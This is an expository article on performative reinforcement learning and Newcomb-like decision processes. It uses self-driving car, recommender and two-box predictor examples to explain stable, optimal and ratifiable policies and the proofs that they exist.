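# Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the deployed policy: performative reinforcement learning and Newcomb-like decision processes

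## Environments that respond to the policy, and where the question came from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

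Suppose a self-driving car comes to a series of identical junctions. It has one state (being at a junction) and two actions, giving way and pressing on. Giving way earns 15 points, for a safe passage with a short delay. Pressing on earns 10, because the time saved does not quite make up for the occasional dent. With γ = 0.9, a car that always gives way can expect 15 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.81 × 15 + … = 150 points. This sum is the value of the policy, and the value function gives it for each starting state. The action value, or Q-value, is what the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy from then on. Pressing on once and then always giving way has a Q-value of 10 + 0.9 × 150 = 145, which is less than 150, so the car has no reason to depart from its policy.

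In a Markov decision process, if a policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, then no other policy has a higher value. Many learning algorithms rely on this fact. They estimate Q-values, shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, and continue until no shift improves the policy.

The fact depends on the assumption that the agent's policy doesn't affect the transitions and rewards, though its actions may change its state. Now suppose that other drivers learn that the car always gives way. They cut in ahead of it, so giving way earns only 5 points, and the value of always giving way drops from 150 to 50. Pressing on when drivers expect the car to stop earns 0, so pressing on once and then giving way again has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is still less than 50. But if the car were known for pressing on, other drivers would keep their distance,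 and it would earn 10 points at each junction, for a value of 100. Always giving way therefore passes the test that identifies the best policy in a fixed environment, even though it has half the value of always pressing on.

The junctions form a policy-dependent environment: its rewards depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the action it takes.

### Drivers and recommender users

The driving story comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, and shows how a sound experiment can mislead. Each morning a car picks at random between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Journeys are slower on careful days, but presumably there are enough fewer accidents to make up for this, so careful driving does better in the experiment. The company then sells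 a whole fleet of careful cars. As other drivers learn how these cars behave, some begin to cut them off or refuse them right of way. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and part of the safety gain is lost. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day while other drivers' expectations stayed the same. It could not measure the effect of the expectations themselves, because the random draw had kept them constant.

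A driver in Austin, whose video is the subject of InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even without right of way because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". She is reacting to the policy, since the car has not yet done anything. Better evidence comes from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, who searched recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars in the same traffic. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars.

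The difference looks solid, but its cause is less clear. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both hold. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will not contest the space, or they may judge, without much thought, that a short gap is less risky in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4%), which does not look like the most reckless kind of bullying. The paper treats a larger speed difference at the moment of entry as evidence of exploitation, but that argument seems weak. That speed difference is the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind it, so a large positive figure means that the first car is pulling away and can safely take a shorter gap. Most of the two-metre difference in gaps remained (7.51 against 9.25 metres) in a check that matched the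 speed of the car behind, but not the speed of the car cutting in.

The motive hardly matters for a learner, because on either explanation the car's way of driving has changed the traffic it meets. Controlled studies lend some support to the less flattering explanation. *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (2025) found that people in a driving simulator were more likely to exploit conservative automated vehicles. In some encounters with aggressive vehicles, human drivers became more passive but made riskier manoeuvres, so a reputation for pressing on may be worth less on a real road than the 100 points above. A study summarised in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* found that people at first expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a human, but are then much less ready to return it.

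Changing how the car drives in response to such findings creates a new policy, which drivers can respond to in turn. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres where another car might cut in. If drivers take short gaps because the car accommodates them, a more accommodating car could lead them to do so more often, and the two metres would need to be measured again. Waymo has moved in the opposite direction. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo product director told her that this was necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco, and that overly passive vehicles become disruptive. Bindley herself compares the cars to a nice guy tired of "being taken advantage of", but the director did not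 say that other drivers had been exploiting them.

The same problem arises with recommender systems, because most users have a rough idea of how they work. Bell and colleagues give the example of someone who would like to watch a cat video but doesn't click on it because they know more cat videos will follow. Whether that person clicks depends on both the video and how the system responds to clicks.

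*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models how such restraint can benefit a user. The platform in the model tries to fit each user to one of a few existing types. A naive user clicks on everything they like. If those likes span several types, the only type that fits is a user who clicks on anything, so the platform starts recommending everything with equal probability. A strategic user foresees this and avoids clicking on some videos, including comedy videos they would have enjoyed, so that the platform assigns the user to a type with more suitable recommendations. The platform then has a cleaner record of clicks but a false estimate of the user's taste. If it changed its algorithm, the user would click differently even though their taste was the same.

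*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with a custom-built music player, in which participants received different information about the recommendation algorithm and different incentives. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to recommenders in ordinary life, and some said they ignore content they like to avoid being shown too much of it. Participants had just spent a session thinking about a recommendation algorithm, so they may have been quicker than most people to remember doing this. The share is therefore probably better treated as evidence that the habit is common than as an estimate for the whole population.

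### The predictor and the two boxes

Philosophers had argued about an extreme case of policy-dependence for decades before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and published it in 1969, and many papers followed. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that he returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

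In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before you came in, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

One argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now can change what the opaque box holds. If it holds the million, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing, so you are $1,000 better off either way.

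The other argument is based on average winnings. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both get the million only when the predictor is wrong, and average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem as a conflict between two standard principles. Under the dominance principle, you should take an option that does better in every possible state of the world. Under the principle of expected utility, you should take the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. Philosophers have not settled the problem. Of the 1,071 who answered the question in the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and about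 30% gave some other answer.

The usual form of the puzzle poses no special difficulty for a reinforcement learner. If the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, then each action has a fixed average payoff, $990,000 for taking one box or $11,000 for taking both, and an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem. Bell and colleagues therefore have the predictor read the agent's policy instead. The predictor knows the probability that the agent will take one box or both, and fills the opaque box accordingly, but does not know how the random draw will turn out. They argue that this version suits artificial agents better, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities behind its choices.

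With that change, the puzzle has the same structure as the junction. Taking both boxes corresponds to giving way, because each earns slightly more points than the alternative, whatever the other side already expects. Being an agent that takes both boxes corresponds to having a reputation for giving way, which loses far more points than the act itself gains. The points in the junction example are the payoffs that Bell and colleagues assign to the boxes. They call the general model a Newcomb-like decision process, and its environment can react to the policy in any way, rational or not. The model does not require such an accurate predictor, which may never exist. It also applies when drivers have only a vague and partly mistaken idea of how cautious cars behave.

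### Predictions that change what they predict

The second line of work began with supervised learning, where a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome and takes no actions of its own. For example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the repayments harder to meet, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. Their other examples are traffic forecasts, because drivers change their routes in response, and predictions of where crime will occur, because police who act on them may deter it.

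Social scientists and economists had studied such effects for a long time. In machine learning they tended to appear as an unexplained nuisance. Some time after deployment the data no longer resembled the training data, and engineers retrained the model on newer data, only for the data to change again. Earlier research on drifting data allowed the drift to have any cause, so little could be proved about where retraining leads. Perdomo and colleagues assume more narrowly that the deployed model determines the distribution of the data, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution twice. They prove that under certain conditions repeated retraining converges to a model that is the best one for the data it produces. Such a model need not be the best one to deploy, since a different model might produce data on which its own errors would be smaller.

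Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended performative prediction to agents that act over many steps. Their motivating examples are also recommenders and self-driving cars. When a policy changes the transition probabilities, it also changes which states an agent can reach and how often, so the set of possible patterns of behaviour shifts from one round to the next. The bank does not have this complication, because it can still choose from the same set of models when its borrowers change. Mandal and colleagues describe performative prediction for sequential decisions as mostly unexplored before their paper, and name the work of Bell and colleagues as a possible exception.

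Suppose the company with the cautious fleet now does what the bank's engineers do. It observes the traffic around its cars, computes the best way to drive in that traffic, installs the result and observes again. With the points given above, giving way beats pressing on by 5 in every kind of traffic the company could observe, so every round of retraining produces a car that gives way, with a value of 50 where 100 was possible. This small example was built to make the gap clear, and most real environments respond to the policy only in part. But whenever the policy changes the environment, we can ask what a learner arrives at and whether it is the best policy.

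## How the two frameworks model the response

In these environments, a policy both picks the agent's actions and affects the rewards and transitions that those actions produce. To compare policies, we need to vary the policy in one of these roles while holding it fixed in the other.

### Two slots in the value function

Mandal and colleagues write M(π) for the decision process that arises when the agent adopts policy π:

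M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions and ρ the distribution of the starting state. These stay the same whatever the agent does, and so does the discount factor γ. Only the transition function P_π and the reward function r_π change with the policy. An agent could follow one policy, π, in the environment that another policy, π′, has produced, so the value function has a slot for each:

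V^π_π′(ρ) = E[r_π′(s₀, a₀) + γ r_π′(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_π′(s₂, a₂) + …]

The upper policy chooses the actions, and the lower policy determines the rewards and transitions. When both are the same policy, the result is that policy's performative value. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which P_π and r_π are the same for every π, as Chen and Huang (2025) note in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In that case, the lower policy doesn't affect the value.

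For the car at the junctions, with γ = 0.9, the four combinations have these values:

| | Traffic used to a car that gives way | Traffic used to a car that presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Car gives way | 50 | 150 |
| Car presses on | 0 | 100 |

The performative values are 50 and 100. A car with a reputation for pressing on would get 150 if it started to give way, but only until other drivers noticed. The company would also calculate 150 for giving way if it measured the traffic around assertive cars and assumed that this traffic would stay the same.

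In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) use the two slots to split the gain from a change of policy into two parts. If the car switches from giving way to pressing on, its value falls from 50 to 0 while the traffic is unchanged, then rises to 100 once the traffic has adjusted. The net gain of 50 consists of a loss of 50 from the new actions and a gain of 100 from the new environment. A learner that treats the environment as fixed accounts only for the loss.

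The literature uses "deployed" in two ways. Mandal and colleagues use it for the policy that changes the environment, while Basu and colleagues use it for the upper policy and call the lower one "environment-inducing". On a real road, a car's deployed policy eventually serves as both the upper and the lower policy.

### The policy as an argument

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomb-like decision process (NDP) as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩ with finitely many states and actions. The transition function T(s, a, π) gives the next state, and the reward function R(s, a, s′, π) gives a bounded reward for moving from s to s′. Both may be random, and both take the whole policy as an argument as well as the action taken.

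T and R are defined even for actions that π never takes. A car that always gives way never observes the reward for pressing on in the traffic its policy produces, but we need that reward to tell whether giving way is the best response to that traffic. P_π and r_π are also defined for actions that π never takes, so the two frameworks are the same in this respect.

The two frameworks also agree on most of the rest. Fixing the policy argument of an NDP gives an ordinary Markov decision process, where T supplies P_π and the average of R supplies r_π. Conversely, any rule that assigns a decision process M(π) to every policy defines an NDP. M(π) includes the starting distribution ρ, while Bell and colleagues leave it outside their tuple, though they point out that it matters more than usual. In a Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state, but in an NDP the best policy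 can depend on where the agent starts. For example, a car might work in one of two towns and never travel between them, while drivers in the first town have heard how it behaves in the second. If the car starts in the first town, it should choose its behaviour in the second purely for its reputation, whereas if it starts in the second, it bears the direct consequences of that behaviour.

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. In the version of Bell and colleagues, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are then

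- 10p for taking one box
- 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p for taking both.

At every value of p, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. But a policy that takes one box with probability p averages p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

The two slots show why these facts are compatible. If the agent takes one box with probability q in an environment produced by a policy that does so with probability p, its average reward per step is 10p + 5(1 − q). Raising q alone lowers the reward, while raising p alone increases it by twice as much. The agent has only one policy, so p and q must be equal, and raising them together increases the reward.

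### What the predictor predicts

In the usual form of the puzzle, the predictor forecasts the action. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box always earns 10 and taking both always earns 5. The table compares this version with the one in which the predictor reads the policy.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Policy-reading predictor: one box / both | Action-forecasting predictor: one box / both | Policy's average in either version |
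|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 5 | 10 |

Each policy earns the same average reward in both versions, so the optimal policy is also the same. The versions differ in the average reward for each action. When the predictor forecasts the action, the action with the higher value is the one the better policy takes, so an agent that learns action values will find it. When the predictor reads the policy, taking both boxes always has the higher action value.

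A predictor that reads the policy can also make mistakes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models a predictor with accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. This is equivalent to sampling an action from the policy and reporting the other action with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the forecast does not depend on the policy.

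With 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, their calculation shows that the best policy is to take one box when the accuracy α is above 0.55 and both when it is below. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, the threshold would be 0.75, because the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque one still holds up to 10. Once the opaque box is filled, taking both boxes is the better action at every accuracy, by the amount in the transparent box.

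Aryal and colleagues also ran an agent on the problem. It evaluated a range of policies, letting the forecast vary with each, and consistently chose the optimal one. This shows that the agent optimised the right quantity, but not whether it could have learned that quantity from experience, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

### How sharply the environment may respond

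Bell and colleagues mostly study continuous NDPs, in which a small enough change in the policy makes only a small change in T and R. A predictor that knows p exactly and fills the box only when p exceeds 0.5 would break this condition, because the box switches from always empty to always full at that threshold.

They expect continuity in practice because even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it. The predictor can still run the program several times and count the results. If it runs the program once and copies the outcome, it fills the box with probability p, as in the example above. If it runs the program 101 times and follows the majority, the probability of a full box rises steeply but continuously, from about 0.16 at p = 0.45 to about 0.84 at p = 0.55.

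Continuity also matters for exploration. A car that normally gives way can learn about pressing on only by trying it, which changes its policy. If it presses on at one junction in a hundred, it measures average rewards of 0.1 and 5.1, instead of the 0 and 5 it would face under the pure policy. In a discontinuous environment, even very rare experiments could change the reaction considerably.

Mandal and colleagues need a stronger condition, called sensitivity, which puts a limit on the steepness:

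‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖

The double bars denote distance, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The letter d stands for an occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This bound is called a Lipschitz condition. Every response that satisfies it is continuous, but some continuous responses violate it. For example, if the box were full with probability √p, the response would be continuous but infinitely steep at p = 0. The 101-run predictor satisfies the bound with a large constant, and the size of the constant affects whether retraining converges.

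Chen and Huang add a smoothness condition, which limits how fast the slope of the response can change and so rules out kinks as well as jumps. For example, if drivers ignore a car's caution up to some threshold and react in proportion to any caution above it, their response would meet the sensitivity condition but not the smoothness condition.

Perfectly rational drivers might fail all of these conditions. If they cut in whenever they benefit even slightly, traffic changes abruptly at the point where cutting in starts to benefit them. Game theorists study such cases as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. Neither framework requires the environment to choose the best reply. Bell and colleagues doubt that it would, since most people probably don't reason rationally about unlikely disasters such as car crashes and have only a simplified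 picture of how an automated car behaves.

### Responding to visits or to the policy

Mandal and colleagues first define the environment M(π) as a function of the policy. To prove that a stable solution exists, they then define it as a function of the occupancy measure instead, which changes what the environment can respond to.

Performative reinforcement learning recovers a policy from an occupancy measure by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to the state. This ratio is undefined for a state the agent never visits, so every action there is assigned the same probability. Suppose a car would never yield to a driver who has cut in. If everyone knows this, nobody cuts in, and the car never visits the state in which someone has. With two actions available, the recovered policy yields half the time in that state, and the environment responds to that policy instead of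 the car's actual one. The model therefore cannot represent a threat that deters everyone. An NDP can, because T and R depend on the policy itself.

Rarely visited states cause a milder form of the same problem. If the expected number of visits to a state is 0.01, the policy there can change completely while the occupancy measure barely changes. Drivers who care about the car's behaviour in that state will then look extremely sensitive to the occupancy measure. Chen and Huang instead measure sensitivity to the policy, and assume that every state receives at least a fixed share of the visits under every policy, which rules out the untested threat.

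The value of ε_r also depends on whether the change in reward is measured against the policy or the occupancy measure. In the Newcomb example, moving from p = 0 to p = 1 raises both rewards by 10. Measured against the policy, ε_r is 10. Measured against the occupancy measure with γ = 0.9, it is 1, because the expected discounted visits add up to 10, which makes the distance between the two occupancy measures ten times the distance between the policies. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

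### Before or after deployment

The examples that motivate the two frameworks differ in when the environment responds. In the performative reinforcement learning example, a car company installs a policy and the traffic changes afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor sets up the boxes before the agent chooses. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the two theories give opposite advice only if the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction.

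The mathematics does not represent this difference, because M(π) and the pair T, R both specify the rules that apply under policy π, but not when the environment obtained information about π. The difference also disappears when a learner faces the problem repeatedly. Although the learner cannot change what today's box holds, it can change its policy before the predictor reads it tomorrow.

The two frameworks differ in how often the policy changes. The agents that Bell and colleagues study can revise their policies after every step, and the next reward depends on the revised policy. The learner of Mandal and colleagues keeps one policy until it has observed the new environment, then computes the next. Both models assume that the environment has fully adjusted to a policy by the time the learner observes the result. In the loan market that Basu and colleagues describe, by contrast, the average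 credit score moves only part of the way in each round.

### Does randomness rule out an equilibrium?

Mandal and colleagues see a deeper difference between the frameworks. When discussing related work, they say that transitions and rewards in the model of Bell and colleagues depend "non-deterministically" on the deployed policy, and that this dependence therefore leads to no notion of equilibrium. Basu and colleagues repeat the description but not the conclusion about equilibrium.

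The description probably comes from the definition of an NDP, which calls T and R nondeterministic functions. But Bell and colleagues also say that a policy "nondeterministically maps states to actions", which plainly means that the agent draws an action from probabilities given by the policy. T and R work in the same way. If a policy takes one box with probability 0.3, the opaque box is sometimes full and sometimes empty, but the expected reward is always 3 for taking one box and 8 for taking both. Ordinary Markov decision processes have random outcomes too, and so does M(π).

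The objection would be stronger if chance determined the environment itself, but the definition of an NDP includes no lasting random draw of this kind. With such a draw, deploying a cautious fleet could lead, on a coin toss, either to a city that exploits it for years or to one that never notices. The same policy could then produce two different decision processes, and a policy that was best in one might not be best in the other.

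Bell and colleagues also define a kind of equilibrium. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if it plays only actions with the highest expected return given that policy, and they prove that every continuous NDP has one. When the environment is an opponent in a symmetric game who follows the same policy as the agent, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An NDP may lack a ratifiable policy if its response is discontinuous, but randomness does not prevent one from existing. The remark by Mandal and colleagues looks like a misreading, though none of their theorems depends on it.

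### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, allows an even wider range of responses. Its extended environments take the agent and the history so far as inputs, and can simulate what the agent would do after any other history. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not achieve this, because the agent would remember its first attempt. In the paper's software, the environment makes fresh copies of the agent and trains them on the histories it simulates.

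In one of their examples, a button appears on a random quarter of turns. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. On the other turns, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment checks whether the agent would have pressed the button if it had been there, and gives −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that always presses averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never presses averages 0.5. But whenever the button appears, pressing it is the better action, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps.

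For an agent without memory, the button problem is a two-state NDP, since the reward in one state depends on the policy in the other. Alexander and colleagues describe their framework as a generalisation of NDPs, which in their account cover only alternatives that differ from the true history in the latest observation. An extended environment can also use histories that could never occur. Alexander and colleagues construct two agents that choose action *a* in every situation they can reach. The environment simulates each agent after a history in which it has already chosen *b*. One agent would go back to *a* and receives a reward of 1. The other would choose *b* again and receives nothing, although the two agents' actual behaviour is identical.

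## Stable policies and optimal policies

The value V^π_π′ has one slot for the policy that chooses the actions and another for the policy that determines the environment, so a policy can be the best one in two different senses. Call the policy in question σ:

- σ is optimal if V^σ_σ(ρ) ≥ V^π_π(ρ) for every policy π
- σ is stable if V^σ_σ(ρ) ≥ V^π_σ(ρ) for every policy π.

The definitions differ in a single subscript. A policy σ is optimal if its value in its own environment is at least as high as each rival's value in the environment that rival would produce. It is stable if no rival has a higher value than σ in σ's environment. Mandal and colleagues took both definitions from performative prediction, which compares models by their error on the data that results from deploying them. A stable policy cannot have a higher performative value than an optimal one. If the environment does not depend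 on the policy, the two definitions coincide.

Stability and optimality correspond to two kinds of game. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a game in which a forecaster announces a probability and the other player's best reply is the probability that the announcement brings about. If the players move simultaneously, the Nash equilibria are the stable forecasts. If the forecaster commits first and the other player replies, the game gives the optimal forecasts. A stable policy is thus a best reply to the environment as it stands, while an optimal policy accounts for how the environment will respond to it.

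Stability is easier to check than optimality. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that data from a deployed model generally can't be used to tell how another model would perform once deployed. A company with cautious cars can measure the traffic around them and calculate whether another way of driving would do better in that traffic, but it can't measure the traffic around assertive cars without putting some on the road.

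Bell and colleagues use a third concept, ratifiability, which comes from philosophy. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, traces it to Richard Jeffrey, who suggested picking an option that you would still consider best once you had decided on it. In a Newcomb-like decision process, the policy is the choice and the action drawn from it is the act. Let q_π(a | s) be the Q-value of action a in state s under policy π, in the environment that π produces. Bell and colleagues define two versions of ratifiability on a given set of states:

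- π is strongly ratifiable if, in each of those states, π(a | s) > 0 implies q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)
- π is weakly ratifiable if, in each of those states, π(a | s) > 0 and π(b | s) > 0 imply q_π(a | s) = q_π(b | s).

The weak version compares only the actions the policy plays, so every deterministic policy satisfies it, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, only taking both boxes satisfies the strong version.

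When there is only one state, a policy is stable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable. With the environment fixed, each action has a fixed expected reward, and a policy earns a weighted average of these rewards. The average reaches its maximum only if all the weight is on the actions with the highest reward, which is what strong ratifiability requires.

### States the policy never reaches

With several states the two conditions can differ. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows how. For any rival π in the environment of σ,

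V^π_σ(ρ) − V^σ_σ(ρ) = Σ_s d(s) A(s)

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits that π makes to state s, and A(s) = Σ_a (π(a | s) − σ(a | s)) q_σ(a | s) is the gain from following π for one step in s and σ from then on.

If σ is strongly ratifiable in every state, A(s) is never positive, so no rival does better and σ is stable. Conversely, suppose σ sometimes plays an inferior action in a state it reaches. A rival that plays the best action in that state and copies σ everywhere else also reaches the state and gains there, so σ is not stable. This argument fails for states that σ never reaches, because the rival never reaches them either. A stable policy must therefore be strongly ratifiable in the states it reaches, but it can do anything in the others.

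A trip with two decisions shows why the unreached states matter. A car can take the main road, which earns 9 points and ends the trip, or a side road, which earns nothing and leads to a junction. At the junction, turning left earns y points and turning right earns nothing, and the trip ends either way. With γ = 0.9, the side road followed by a left turn is worth 0.9y. One possible policy takes the main road but would turn right if it reached the junction.

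If y = 5, the policy is stable, because the side road is worth at most 4.5. It isn't ratifiable at the junction, where turning left would earn 5 points more. If y = 20, the policy is no longer stable, because taking the side road and then turning left is worth 18. But it is still strongly ratifiable in the one state it reaches. The Q-value of the side road is 0 there, because it is calculated with the car following its policy afterwards and turning right. The policy has to change in two places at once to improve, so ratifiability in the reached states is not enough for stability.

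*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) defines two measures based on this difference. The global stability gap is the most any rival can gain in σ's environment, so it weights each A(s) by how often the rival visits s. The local gap weights each A(s) by how often σ visits s, which leaves out states σ never reaches. With y = 20, the policy above has a local gap of 0 and a global gap of 9. Mandal proves that a policy's local gap is zero exactly when no small change to the policy improves it to first order with the environment held fixed.

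The environment in this example has so far been ordinary, but if it responds to the policy, behaviour in an unreached state can also change the rewards elsewhere. Take the car that would never yield to a driver who has cut in. Suppose the trip starts on the open road, where each step earns 10 points. When someone has cut in, yielding earns 5 and refusing loses 20. At each step, the probability that someone cuts in equals the probability that the car would yield.

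A car that would always refuse to yield always has an open road, so its policy has a value of 100. This policy is stable, because every policy has a value of 100 in the traffic that results from it. If someone did cut in, however, yielding would be worth 25 points more than refusing, so the policy is not ratifiable in that state. A car that always yields is ratifiable in both states, but from the second step on someone has always cut in, and its value is only 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. Game theorists call a threat like the first car's non-credible, and often exclude equilibria that depend on one. Requiring ratifiability in every state also excludes the first car's policy here, which lowers the value from 100 to 55.

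### When a stable policy exists

Every continuous NDP has an optimal policy. As Bell and colleagues observe, the performative value is continuous on the closed and bounded set of policies, so it reaches a maximum. A stable policy need not maximise the performative value, so proving that a stable policy exists requires a different argument.

Let φ(π) be the set of best responses to π, meaning the policies that are optimal in the environment π produces. A policy π is stable if it is a best response to itself, so that π ∈ φ(π). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable policy exists if three conditions hold. First, the set of all policies is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Second, each φ(π) is non-empty and convex. Third, φ has a closed graph: if policies πₙ converge to π, and best responses σₙ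 ∈ φ(πₙ) converge to a policy σ, then σ ∈ φ(π).

An example from Halpern shows what the last condition does. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue box, whichever it expects the agent not to choose. If the agent always chooses red, blue would have been better, and vice versa, so neither choice is ratifiable. In a randomized version, the agent chooses red with probability p, and the predictor puts the money in the blue box with the same probability. The best response is red when p is below 0.5 and blue when p is above 0.5. When p is 0.5, the boxes are equally good, so every mixture is a best response, including the even mix, which is therefore ratifiable.

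Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that every continuous NDP has a policy that is strongly ratifiable in all states. Mandal and colleagues also apply the theorem, but to occupancy measures, because the best policies may not form a convex set. For example, in the trip with the side road, both routes are worth 9 if y = 10. One best policy takes the main road and would turn right at the junction, and another takes the side road and turns left. The policy halfway between them takes the side road half the time and then turns left half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.75.

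Averaging the occupancy measures of the two policies avoids this. In the average, the car takes each road half the time and turns left whenever it reaches the junction, so the value is still 9. With occupancy measures, finding a best response becomes a linear programme. The learner chooses d ≥ 0 to maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), subject to a rule that the visits to each state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

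Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s′, a, s)

The current occupancy measure determines the rewards r and transitions P, which stay fixed during the calculation. Because the objective and constraints are linear, any average of two solutions is also a solution. The sensitivity condition ensures that r and P vary continuously with the occupancy measure. A stable solution exists for any finite ε_r and ε_p, but retraining is not guaranteed to find it.

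The difficulty that Mandal and colleagues describe arises only if "best" means best from the given starting point, so it doesn't undermine the theorem of Bell and colleagues. The policy that would turn right at the junction is best for a car that starts at the beginning of the trip, but not for one that starts at the junction. If φ(π) contains only policies that are best from every state, then each state has a set of best actions, and any mixture of those actions is also best. So occupancy measures aren't needed to prove existence, although the linear programme is useful for studying retraining.

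Both proofs depend on continuity. Suppose the predictor with the red and blue boxes puts the money in the blue box whenever p is at least 0.5, and in the red box otherwise. At p = 0.5 the only best response is to choose blue, so no policy is a best response to itself. Every policy earns at least $500 less than it could in the environment it produces. Halpern considers a different discontinuity, in which the predictor puts the money in the red box if the agent randomises at all. Choosing red with probability 0.999 then earns $999 on average, within a dollar of the best response, but choosing red for certain earns nothing, because the predictor moves the money to the blue box. No policy is ratifiable. No policy is optimal either, because the agent can get as close to $1,000 as it likes without reaching it.

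Jumps can also occur without such an odd predictor. Halpern points out that randomising takes mental effort, and describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which randomising at all lowers a player's payoff by a small fixed amount. However small the amount, the game has no equilibrium. A player who randomises can avoid this loss by always playing a best reply, but when both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would rather switch.

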